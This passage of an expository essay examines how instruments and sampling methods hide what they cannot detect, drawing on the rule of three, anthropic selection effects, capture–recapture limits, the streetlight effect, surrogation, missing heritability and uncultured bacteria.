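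A smaller share of non-metal objects could still have escaped notice. If that share is p, the chance of finding none among n randomly chosen objects is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a hundred objects, the non-metal share is below about 3% with 95% confidence, meaning that any larger share would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

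Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in a series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can't rule out a risk of 3 in 100. The paper gives the formula for series of more than 30 cases because it is too rough for shorter ones. The rule applies only to patients like those in the series, so a surgeon who turned away frail patients would learn little about the risk to them.

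*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper limit chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and that different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting advice. If a searcher starts by treating every possible share of non-metal objects as equally probable, then after a hundred metal finds, the chance that the next object is non-metal is 1 in 102. Another standard starting assumption, which gives extra weight to shares near 0 and 100%, makes it 1 in 202. A searcher who plans for the upper limit of three non-metal objects in every hundred is planning for three to six times as many as these calculations suggest. The paper recommends using what people already know, which here might be that picnickers have been leaving plastic bottles in the field for years.

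The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same contrast with Eddington's fishing net in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. The net would have to sample fish of every size at random for a catch of large fish to be good evidence that few small ones remain. Bostrom uses the net to illustrate a selection effect, a bias that comes from how people collect data.

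Bostrom's best-known case is the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which forecast an easy win for Alf Landon in the 1936 presidential election. Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, but Roosevelt was especially popular among poor people, who often had neither a telephone nor a car. Differences in who replied were just as important. George Gallup, a rival pollster, predicted the magazine's mistaken figure to within 1% from a sample a thousandth of the size. Surveying more addresses from the same sources would not have helped, because the larger sample would have been skewed in the same ways.

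### What a track record is a sample of

A method's track record is also a sample of problems. It is evidence that the method can solve any problem only to the extent that people chose those problems independently of the method. If they used the method when a problem looked suitable for it, the record is weak evidence about other problems, just as digging where a metal detector signals reveals little about what else is buried.

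Most real records mix problems chosen to suit the method with problems chosen independently of it. Suppose researchers have solved 100 problems with some method, but chose 90 of them because they looked suitable, while outsiders picked the other ten at random. Only those ten are a fair test of how many problems the method can't solve. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails on up to about 26% of problems. If all 100 had been picked at random, that upper limit would be about 3%.

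Rosenberg argues from three and a half centuries of physical explanation, a record that is mixed in this way. Physicists often work on questions that they can measure and express mathematically, and their successes there are weak evidence about other questions. Darwin's success with living things is stronger evidence, because Kant had singled them out in advance as beyond this kind of explanation, but a few such cases cannot support a claim about everything.

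A method's record has to include its failures too. Bostrom quotes a story from Francis Bacon about a visitor to a temple who is shown a picture of people who made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. The visitor asks where the people who drowned after making their vows are painted. Bostrom's modern example is the stock market. The most complete long-run figures come from the American and British exchanges, which have traded continuously for more than a century. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out some exchanges elsewhere, so an investor who looks only at the two long records may expect too much from shares. A method's record should also include the problems it hasn't solved, even if its users expect to solve them later.

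### When the observer is the filter

Like nets and address lists, the need for an observer to exist in a suitable place also filters data. Bostrom calls the resulting biases observation selection effects.

For example, we can't infer from the evolution of intelligent life on Earth that it evolves on many similar planets. Whether such life is common or rare, any beings who ask how common it is will find that it evolved on their own planet. The observation is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses, as long as intelligent life was likely to appear somewhere. It does count against the hypothesis that such life is so improbable that it would probably never have appeared anywhere.

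Asking more observers would not help. Bostrom imagines contacting every other intelligent species telepathically and asking whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them would say yes, and we would still not know how many planets never produced intelligent life. These species are like the hundred metal objects the searcher found by following the detector.

For such cases, Bostrom proposes the Self-Sampling Assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. A review of *Anthropic Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* identifies the choice of reference class as the main difficulty. The class might include all humans, all intelligent beings or only people who have thought about the question, and different choices can give different answers. Bostrom's later version samples moments of an observer's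 life instead of whole observers, which gives more freedom in choosing the class but doesn't determine which choice is right.

The review also criticizes Bostrom's rule that a more specific description of the evidence should override a vaguer one when they lead to different conclusions. In its example, a demographer reads in a newspaper that three named film stars died in one week and uses the number three to estimate the death rate among film stars. According to the review, the deaths of those particular people have no bearing on the rate, so Bostrom's rule would force the demographer to discard a sensible estimate. But a higher death rate among film stars would also make each of those three deaths more probable, which weakens the example. The estimate is sensible because the newspaper reports such deaths whoever the victims are.

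Bradley, in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, also argues that what a case is evidence for depends on how it comes to be observed. Some philosophers argue that life in our universe is evidence for many universes, since with enough of them at least one would probably suit life. Critics compare this to walking into a casino, seeing a double six and concluding that the dice must have been rolled many times before. Bradley replies that the comparison ignores how a universe with life gets selected for observation, and that life is still evidence for many universes once we account for this.

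A related dispute is about whether the universe was designed. Life as we know it apparently could not exist if certain physical constants had been slightly different, and some people take this as evidence that a designer chose them. Opponents object that nobody could have observed constants unsuitable for life, so the observation was certain with or without a designer. If that is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the searcher's hundred metal finds.

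Defenders of the design argument often reply with a story about a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all dozen marksmen miss. The prisoner could never have observed the opposite result, but surely has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Opponents can answer that the prisoner was alive before the shots, when survival was far from certain, whereas nobody existed before the physical constants had their values.

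Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, argues that the objection to the design argument fails. Most philosophers accept that people should use all their evidence, including what they know about how they got it. For the design argument, they disagree about whether to take the existence of observers for granted before calculating the likelihoods or to count it as part of what the hypotheses must explain. Bayes' rule does not settle that. This problem does not arise with a metal detector, because the searcher exists whatever is in the ground and can write down the rule for digging in advance.

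### Estimating what two detectors missed

Searchers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed without digging up the whole field. Ecologists have long done this by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, works with any two incomplete lists if someone can tell which items are on both. As *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains, the lists tend to overlap more when the population is small.

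Suppose one metal detector finds 60 objects in a field and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 50 finds are half the total, the field contains

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

objects. The detectors found 80 different objects between them, which leaves about 20 that both missed.

If a thousand plastic bottles were added to the field, the first detector would still find 60 objects and the second 50, with 30 in common, so the estimate would stay at 100. That may be a good estimate of the number of metal objects, but it would be too low by a factor of eleven for all the objects in the field.

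Capture–recapture requires every item to have a non-zero chance of detection. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, notes that researchers usually dismiss this restriction by saying they are "only estimating the observable portion of the population." That answer is reasonable if they only want to know about the observable portion, but not if they are deminers looking for mines without metal.

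*On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives the mathematical reason why counts of how often each item was found cannot reveal an undetectable group. If a fraction λ of a population is undetectable, the proportions of the whole population found once, twice or three times are all multiplied by 1 − λ. The ratios between them stay the same, and those ratios are all that the counts provide for estimating how many items nobody found.

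### When some objects are harder to find

Even among metal objects, the estimate of 100 assumes that the objects the first detector found are a fair test of the second. If both detectors find shallow objects easily and miss deep ones, the first detector's finds are mostly shallow, so the second looks better than it is.

Suppose the field really contains 200 metal objects. Forty are shallow, and the detectors find 90% and 75% of these. The other 160 are deep, and the detectors find 15% and 12.5%. The average results are:

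| | First detector | Second detector | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Deep | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The bottom row is the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the true number.

Searchers who recorded depth can fix this by applying the formula separately to shallow and deep objects. This gives 36 × 30 / 27 = 40 shallow objects and 24 × 20 / 3 = 160 deep ones, for a total of 200. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such calculations, similarly assumes that the lists are independent among items with the same recorded features. But sorting by material cannot help estimate the number of plastic bottles. Neither detector found any, so the formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined.

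Often nobody has recorded the features that make some items harder to find. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of these differences can then predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. Even very large samples therefore do not determine the population size, which statisticians call "not identifiable" in such cases.

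In a reply that accompanies the paper by Holzmann and colleagues, Link gives an example in which four rounds of searching find 650 items: 280 of them once, 180 twice, 120 three times and 70 in every round. Two models predict exactly these proportions. In one, three quarters of the population have a 25% chance of detection in each round and the rest have a 75% chance, which implies a total of about 853 items. In the other, the chances vary continuously from item to item and many are close to zero, which implies a total of 1,280.

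Ruling out very low chances of capture does not remove the problem. In *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, Huggins (2001) concluded that some extra condition was necessary, and considered requiring every animal to have at least a fixed minimum chance of capture during the study. Link (2004) constructed two populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of capture over six rounds. They produce identical data, but for every 100 animals seen, about 15 are unseen in one population and about 22 in the other.

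Holzmann and colleagues responded that the size is identifiable if researchers commit in advance to one family of models. With four rounds, for example, it is enough to assume that the population consists of at most two groups, each with its own chance of detection. Link agreed but found this "not very reassuring," since researchers usually choose a family for convenience and cannot tell from the data whether they chose correctly. He is right, and his example with 650 items shows how much the estimated size can depend on that choice.

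The data may still establish a minimum. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one way of fitting these models makes the estimates settle on a lower bound for the undetected share. In Link's example, the two-group model gives the smallest total compatible with the proportions, so searchers could report at least 853 items. They could not give a maximum, because any number of items might have a chance of being detected that is close to zero.

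Every capture–recapture estimate relies on an assumption about how the unobserved items relate to the observed ones, and the data cannot test it. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) therefore ask researchers to state that assumption openly, defend it from what they know about the case, and see how the estimate changes under other assumptions. If no assumption is defensible, they recommend giving no estimate. Their case study estimates civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, where the answer matters a great deal and people may be tempted to accept any figure a model produces.

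To find the plastic bottles, searchers need a method that can find plastic, such as digging with a spade. If they dug up a randomly chosen tenth of the field and found 110 bottles, they could estimate that the whole field contains about 1,100. This would be an independent total, meaning one that does not rely on the detectors, and it would show that the searchers' figure of 100 left out most of the buried objects.

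## Why researchers forget what their instruments do not register

People who know from the first day what their instrument can't detect may eventually stop considering it when they decide where to search, what to report and what to believe is there. The searchers who estimated that a field held 100 objects knew that metal detectors don't find plastic, and could have said at any time that their figure left out the bottles.

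In the early 1970s, the American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described this decline in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. Next they disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Then they presume it isn't important, and finally they say it doesn't exist. The sequence became known as the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who followed the Vietnam War through statistics such as counts of enemy dead.

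These stages may not form a single progression, because quite different processes can produce them. A researcher may study walking because step-counter data are cheap, while knowing that swimming matters too. The manager of a company fitness scheme may treat the step count as fitness when making decisions, but admit the difference if asked. A committee may define physical activity as steps, so that swimming no longer counts as activity. After years of successful research on steps, someone may conclude that no other exercise affects health. A reminder that other exercise matters might help the manager, but it would not help the researcher, who already knows this.

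### Searching where the light is

In an old joke, a drunk looks for his wallet under a streetlight. When someone asks why he isn't looking where he dropped it, he says the light is better here. An ethnographer writing in The New Republic tells the joke to students and defines the streetlight effect as researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan drew a similar moral in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) and called it the principle of the drunkard's search.

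Even sensible people can end up searching under the lamp like the drunk. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models several people who choose among projects of unknown value in each of two periods. Everyone sees the results of the first period before choosing again, and people who pick the same project each receive its full value. In one example, five people face five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no other information, people do best if they each try a different project and then all move to the best one they have found. Each person can expect 3.6 in the first period and about 11 in the second, or 14.6 in total.

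Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. Taking it twice guarantees 12. Someone who tried an unknown project alone would expect 3.6 in the first period. In the second, they would take 15 if they had found it and otherwise switch to the 6, for an average of 7.8 and an expected total of 11.4. So nobody explores, and everyone gets 12. If four of the five had tried the four unknown projects, each of those four could have expected a total of about 14.9. Everyone uses accurate information rationally, but nobody considers what their own search would teach the others.

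Hoelzemann and colleagues then ran the game online with 180 participants, 120 of them in the version that matches this example. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a gem of low, medium or high value. When at least one mountain hid a high-value gem, groups that started with no information always found one. When the experimenters revealed a medium gem at the start, groups found a high-value one in only 46% of such rounds. They explored 45% of the hidden mountains, compared with 83% for groups with no information. Revealing a low-value gem did not have this effect. Earnings fell less sharply when a medium gem was revealed, from 73% of the possible maximum to 68%.

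These participants knew the odds of finding something better and chose not to look, so they had not forgotten the other mountains. Their choice also depended on the rewards. When only the first person to pick a mountain could collect its gem, revealing a medium gem made no significant difference. Forgetting may come later, since there are no data from unexplored mountains and newcomers see only the records of explored ones.

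### Genes that few people study

Hoelzemann and colleagues see the same pattern in the search for the genes behind human diseases. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare condition with extremely low HDL cholesterol. Others followed up that lead, and nobody identified the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, were weak. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

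Two diseases could differ for many reasons, so the paper also compares 4,760 of them. Where the best gene researchers had found by 2000 was middling, they were about 11 percentage points less likely to find a major one than where they had only weak candidates (the abstract gives 16 points). A further analysis, meant to isolate cause and effect, uses researchers' tendency to start with genes that humans share with laboratory mice. It gives a difference of 60 points, which is hard to take at face value because the comparison group includes diseases for which researchers already had a major gene by 2000. The paper's score for ranking genes also depends partly on how many sources support them, so a gene that few people study can't easily count as a major find. The game with the gems is better evidence for the mechanism.

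Other evidence also shows that researchers study some genes much more than others. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) predicted how many papers each of 12,948 human genes had received, using only 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and just fifteen of the features did almost as well. These include the length of a gene and the amount of its products in various tissues. Scientists had already suspected that all fifteen affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods.

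History matters as well. The 16% of genes that had appeared in print by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Scientists study some genes more than others partly because they found the important ones first. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show signs of importance, such as links to human traits in surveys of the whole genome, but they received about thirteen times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health followed a similar pattern. The features of the genes predicted funding with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases alone.

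Some genes remain neglected even though modern instruments can test nearly every gene at once. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which these genes drop out. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes responded in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. The gap means little by itself, because an abstract has room for few names and 18,295 is almost every protein-coding gene. But the 161 were far better studied than the rest, as if the alarm had sounded all over the field and the searchers had dug next to the existing holes. The skew remained when the researchers counted only one randomly chosen gene per paper.

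*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same habit in a new field. Genome-wide data pointed to certain human genes, but researchers passed over the ones they had not already studied for other reasons. The paper notes that it was too early to say how much each gene mattered in the disease.

Scientists may avoid neglected genes to protect their careers. Stoeger and colleagues warned that studying them could be risky for junior researchers. But Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001 papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations, while in genome-wide studies a gene's popularity made no significant difference to citations. This is reassuring, but citation counts cover only published papers, so they leave out projects on obscure genes that never produced one.

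Uneven attention can also have causes other than ease of access. *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments* examined a website where scientists criticize published research, and found no streetlight effect after normalizing the figures. Before normalization, journals that anyone can read for free were 33% more common on the site than in the literature as a whole, which suggested that people were checking whatever they could open.

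### When the lamp is the right place to start

If the drunk isn't sure where he dropped the wallet, searching under the lamp may be reasonable. Suppose there is a 10% chance the wallet is under the lamp and a 90% chance it is somewhere in the dark. One look in the right place would find it 90% of the time under the lamp, but only 5% of the time in the dark. His chance of success is then 9% under the lamp (0.10 × 0.90) and 4.5% in the dark (0.90 × 0.05), so he should start under the lamp.

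If he finds nothing, the chance that the wallet is under the lamp falls to about 1% by Bayes' rule. A second look there would succeed about one time in a hundred, compared with one time in twenty for a look in the dark, so he should now search in the dark. Looking where one can see is often efficient, provided that one lowers the estimated chance of success there after each failed search. Researchers who keep returning to the same gene despite disappointing results cannot justify their choice this way.

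In the model of Hoelzemann and colleagues, searchers who share their results do best as a group by taking the known project if better ones are extremely rare. Staying with the known project harms the group when better projects are common enough to be worth a joint search but too rare for anyone to search for them alone.

The wallet calculation also assumes that the searcher's tools are fixed. For someone who has only a metal detector, the best plan is always to look for more metal, but a searcher who reasoned only this way would never buy a spade to look for anything else.

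### When the measure stands in for the thing

A manager whose firm wants satisfied customers may begin to treat the score on a customer survey as if it were satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. They explain it by attribute substitution, a mental shortcut in which people unknowingly answer an easy question in place of a hard one. The manager thinks about last month's score, which is easy to look up, instead of how satisfied the customers are.

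In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that participants were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of the firm's strategy than when it depended on several. The tendency persisted after the experimenters removed the incentive, so wanting a bonus cannot fully explain it.

This last result matters because a bonus can produce the same behaviour in people who aren't confused. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 people recruited online to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine treatments that saved different amounts of money but lowered water quality, all within the acceptable range. Half received a fixed sum and half received 20% of the savings. On the nine-point scale, where higher choices counted as more surrogation, the average was 4.56 with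 fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. But the bonus rewarded the same choices that counted as surrogation, so a participant who worried about the water throughout but wanted the money more would have received the same score as one who never thought about the water.

One of Akinyele's illustrations has the same weakness. University lecturers may raise grades near the end of a semester to get better student evaluations. These lecturers know that good evaluations are different from good teaching, and they are exploiting the difference.

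People may be less likely to lose sight of a goal they helped choose. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that participants who selected the strategy were less prone to surrogation. Discussing the strategy without choosing it did not have this effect. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is consistent with surrogation being a mental shortcut that effort can override, though people who answer slowly may also differ in other ways.

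Paying people on several measures may work partly by reminding them that none of the measures is the goal. But several measures can still miss what a single one missed. A firm could survey its customers about price, service and quality, for example, and still hear nothing from those who had already left.

### Defining the rest away

Surrogation is a mistake most people would admit to making. Operationalism makes a similar substitution on purpose, by defining a concept as whatever a particular procedure measures. The standard example comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in a 1923 magazine article that intelligence is what the tests test. Four years later, in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, the physicist Percy Bridgman turned the idea into a general doctrine. In Bridgman's view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly different concepts, even when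 the numbers agree.

Such definitions make disagreements easier to settle. Two teachers with different ideas of intelligence can argue for years about which of two children is more intelligent. If they agree to define intelligence as the score on a certain test, they can answer the question in an afternoon, and a third teacher can check the result.

Researchers who define intelligence as the test score can no longer ask whether the test leaves out part of intelligence. Eddington's ichthyologist protected his rule about fish in the same way, by defining fish as what his net could catch. Such a definition hides an instrument's limitation more thoroughly than forgetting does, because the limitation can no longer even be stated.

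Boring himself knew that his definition of intelligence was narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, and he offered it as a starting point that psychologists could extend as they learned more. Anyone who revises an intelligence test relies on the same distinction, because calling the new version better, and not just different, requires some idea of intelligence that neither version fully captures.

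The defence of operational definitions therefore holds as long as people treat them as conventions for a particular purpose and are free to replace them. It fails when someone applies a result to the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose a school coaches its pupils on the kinds of puzzle that appear in the test, and their scores rise. By the operational definition, they have become more intelligent. A newspaper that reported this without mentioning the definition would mislead nearly all its readers.

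### From a method to a picture of the world

In the last process, a method turns into a belief about what exists. Burtt warns against making a metaphysics out of a method in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Modern Physical Science*. In the passage that Feser quotes in Public Discourse, Burtt argues that anyone engaged in an important inquiry needs a method and will be constantly tempted to suppose that the universe is the kind of place where that method is bound to succeed.

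Burtt thought people who reject metaphysics are especially exposed to this temptation. Anyone who says we can do without metaphysics is already assuming something about the world and what can be known of it. People who believe they have no such assumptions don't examine them, so their metaphysics is "held uncritically because it is unconscious." It also spreads easily, because others pick it up by insinuation and never hear an argument they could reject. A student might learn in this way which questions count as serious without hearing why the others were dropped.

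Burtt's account of how a rule about procedure can turn into a conviction is plausible, but he drew it from the history of thought, where it is much harder to test than a prediction about a game with gems. It also doesn't fit Rosenberg, who states his metaphysics openly and argues for it at length. Whatever is wrong with his view, he doesn't hold it unconsciously. Burtt's warning applies better to someone who has taken a side without ever considering the question.

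It can also be useful to act as if the world suits one's method, because researchers who give up at the first difficulty never learn what the method can do. A deminer can reasonably start by assuming that every mine in a field contains metal, as nearly all mines do. But if someone steps on a mine in ground where the detector registered nothing, the deminer has to consider that the assumption was wrong. Anyone who would insist, whatever happened, that a mine without metal is impossible has turned a working assumption into a metaphysical claim.

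Someone reaches the last of Yankelovich's four steps only at that point. The players in the gem game reached only the second step. They disregarded the mountains they had not explored, but none of them had any reason to deny that there were better gems behind those mountains.

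## How missed classes of causes have been discovered

Suppose a family puts a plug-in energy meter on every appliance that plugs in, and after a month the readings add up to 290 kilowatt-hours. The electricity company's meter, which measures the whole house, shows 400, so something else used the other 110. Eventually someone remembers the water heater, which had no plug-in meter because it is wired directly into the house's supply.

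More plug-in meters would have missed the heater, just as a second metal detector would have missed the plastic bottles. The family needed an independent total, which the electricity company's meter provided. Scientists have discovered several missed classes of causes in the same way. They got a total from a different kind of measurement, subtracted what their usual instrument accounted for, and asked what could explain the difference.

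Subtraction gives the size of a gap but not its cause. A neighbour might have tapped the cable, or the company's meter might be running fast, in which case no electricity is missing.

### Variants that the chips did not read

Close relatives are more alike in height than distant ones. Geneticists use the size of this effect to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. They usually count only effects that add up gene by gene, not those that depend on particular combinations of genes. Geneticists estimate from family studies that the heritability of height is about 80%.

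But family studies don't identify the genes. To find them, researchers in the 2000s used arrays, chips that check a person's DNA at several hundred thousand to more than a million places where people often differ by a single letter. For each variant, they tested whether carriers were taller on average than non-carriers.

In *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) compared the results of genetic studies with heritability estimates from family studies. Researchers had linked at least 40 places in the genome to height, but together these explained only about 5% of the differences between people. The 18 places linked to type 2 diabetes explained 6% of its heritability. Age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, was an exception, because five places explained half of its heritability. Geneticists had begun to call the missing part "dark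 matter" because they could detect its influence but not see it.

Some of the missing variants might have been on the chips but had effects too weak for a study to confirm, like a pin whose signal stays below a metal detector's threshold. Others might have been absent from the chips, which concentrated on variants present in at least 5% of the population. Those would be more like the plank, which a metal detector can't detect.

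A chip can register a variant it does not read if that variant usually occurs together with one it does read. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to stay together. But a common variant is a poor stand-in for a rare one. If the rare variant occurs on a fraction p of all chromosomes and its common neighbour on a larger fraction q, the neighbour can capture at most

p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

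of the differences between people that the rare variant causes. It captures that much only when every chromosome with the rare variant also carries the common one. For a rare variant on one chromosome in a thousand and a neighbour on 30% of them, the maximum is about 0.2%.

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010) measured the weak effects together in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*. They tested whether, among 3,925 people who were not closely related, pairs who shared slightly more of 294,831 variants were also slightly closer in height. On this measure, the variants explained 45% of the differences in height. So about 40 of the 75 missing percentage points came from a great many variants that were already on the chips, each with an effect too weak to pass the strict tests researchers use when they check hundreds of thousands at once.

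Researchers eventually found many of these variants by using larger samples. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) used data from 5.4 million people to identify 12,111 variants that together account for 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry. They account for only 10–20% in other populations, probably because the variants on the chips are less reliable proxies for nearby variants there.

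About 35 points were still missing. Yang and colleagues calculated that variants with a frequency below 10% could account for them, but did not show that these variants actually did. If most variants that affect height were this rare, correcting for the chips' poor coverage of them would raise the estimate from 45% to 84%, with a standard error of 16 points.

### Sequencing the whole genome

Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of a person's DNA instead of checking places chosen in advance. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026, published online in November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues used it to study 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They measured how much 40 million variants, some found on only one chromosome in 10,000, together affected 34 traits and diseases.

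The independent total came from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same Biobank, so differences in how two studies measured a trait could not create a false gap. On average, sequencing captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points from common variants (those with a frequency of at least 1%) and 20 from rarer ones.

The average conceals large differences between traits:

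| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from sequencing | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 80% |
| Body mass index | 0.392 | 0.339 | 86% |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.239 | 0.228 | 95% |
| White blood cell count | 0.319 | 0.324 | 102% |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 49% |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 34% |

Sequencing cannot really capture more than the whole, so the 102% for white blood cells reflects error in one or both estimates. If the total has a standard error of a and the part accounted for has a standard error of b, and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of

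√(a² + b²)

The gap for body mass index is 0.053, with a standard error of about 0.025, so the evidence that anything is missing is fairly weak. The gap for height is 0.173, about fifteen times its standard error.

Wainschtein and colleagues list several possible sources of the remaining 12%: even rarer variants, long rearrangements of DNA that their sequencing method reads poorly, and the roughly 8% of human DNA missing from the reference map they used to assemble the genomes. When they added the very rarest variants, the estimate for number of children rose from about 0.075 to 0.126, close to the figure from relatives. They advise caution about this result because the same method gave impossible negative values for many other traits.

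The 20 points for rare variants may be too high an average for human traits in general. The researchers started with 41 traits and kept only those with some statistical evidence that rare variants mattered, which favours traits with high estimates. Hawkes and colleagues, in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, applied a different method to Biobank genomes and attributed 11.2% of the heritability of height to rarer variants, but only 0.1% for body mass index. Rare variants clearly contribute to height, but their share for many other traits is uncertain.

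Even where sequencing accounts for nearly all the heritability, geneticists can't yet identify most of the variants responsible. Wainschtein and colleagues found 886 associations between individual rare variants and traits, which on average explained 11% of the rare-variant heritability. They could estimate only the combined contribution of the other rare variants.

### Microbes that would not grow

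For over a century, microbiologists have counted bacteria by growing them on dishes of nutrient jelly, a technique that Robert Koch, Fannie Hesse and Julius Petri helped develop. A researcher spreads a diluted sample over the jelly, waits for each cell that can live there to multiply into a visible colony, and counts the colonies.

A microscope gives an independent count, since a cell doesn't have to grow to be visible. In 1932 Razumov compared microscope and plate counts for water from nutrient-poor habitats. According to *Cultivating marine bacteria under laboratory conditions*, the microscope count was higher by several orders of magnitude. In 1985 Staley and Konopka named this discrepancy the "great plate count anomaly." *Particle-associated bacteria in seawater dominate the colony-forming microbiome on ZoBell marine agar* reports that they put the share of cells that formed colonies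 at 0.1% to 1%.

Scientists had largely forgotten the early studies by the time later methods made the gap hard to ignore, according to *From cultured to uncultured genome sequences*. This fits the pattern in which researchers stop thinking about what their instruments miss. It also shows that finding a gap isn't enough if nobody can investigate it. Many bacteria look alike under a microscope, so the extra cells could have been familiar species in poor condition.

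Gene sequencing let biologists identify bacteria that they had not been able to grow in the laboratory. All bacteria carry a gene for part of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins, and its sequence differs between species. From the 1980s, biologists extracted this gene directly from water and soil and read it without growing anything. In 1990 they reported an unknown group of bacteria in the Sargasso Sea, which they called SAR11. It is among the most abundant groups of organisms in the ocean, but nobody grew a member of it in the laboratory until 2002, when researchers used sterilised seawater with very little added food.

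Standard dishes had missed such bacteria partly because the jelly contained far more nutrients than seawater. Some species also cannot grow alone because they depend on substances their neighbours release. Many gut bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen, and slow growers may not form a visible colony before the researcher stops looking.

### What does "1% culturable" mean?

The 1% figure later became the general claim that only 1% of microbes can be grown. Staley and Konopka had compared the number of colonies with the number of cells, not the number of culturable species with the total number of species, and the two percentages can be very different. In a sample of 1,000 cells, for example, 900 might belong to one species that won't grow on the dish and the other 100 to twenty species that will. At most 10% of the cells would form colonies, but 95% of the species would be culturable. *Effects of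 sample handling and cultivation bias on the specificity of bacterial communities in keratose marine sponges* criticizes microbiologists for overlooking this difference.

The share of bacteria that grow in the lab also depends on the place and the method. In wastewater, *Characterization of Environmental and Cultivable Antibiotic-Resistant Microbial Communities Associated with Wastewater Treatment* found that 13.4% of the types of bacteria detected by sequencing grew on dishes. In the open ocean, *Top abundant deep ocean heterotrophic bacteria can be retrieved by cultivation* found that between 0.01% and 3.5% of cells formed colonies, depending on the sample. Other researchers grew marine bacteria in liquid instead of on jelly and reached 35% and 50%.

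In 2019 Adam Martiny compared gene sequences from many environments with those of laboratory strains and argued that a high proportion of bacteria are culturable. Steen, Crits-Christoph and colleagues disagreed that same year in *High proportions of bacteria and archaea across most biomes remain uncultured*. The results of such comparisons depend on how similar two sequences must be for researchers to count them as the same kind of organism. Under a loose standard, one laboratory strain can represent many wild relatives, some of which may never have been cultured.

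The microscope count can also mislead, because any dead cells it includes inflate the estimate of living bacteria. *Running after ghosts* raises this possibility for the human gut, where researchers estimate that 80% of bacteria have not yet been cultured. Dead cells may explain some of that gap, but they can't explain the earlier failure to culture SAR11, which researchers eventually grew. The 1% figure reasonably describes what standard dishes recover from many natural waters, but it is a poor estimate of how many species could ever grow in a laboratory.

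### Infections that nobody tested for

Doctors who suspect a brain infection usually test for particular organisms. A common method, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), uses short pieces of DNA that match a known virus or bacterium and copies only the genetic material they match. If the patient has an organism the test doesn't cover, the result is the same as for a patient with no infection.

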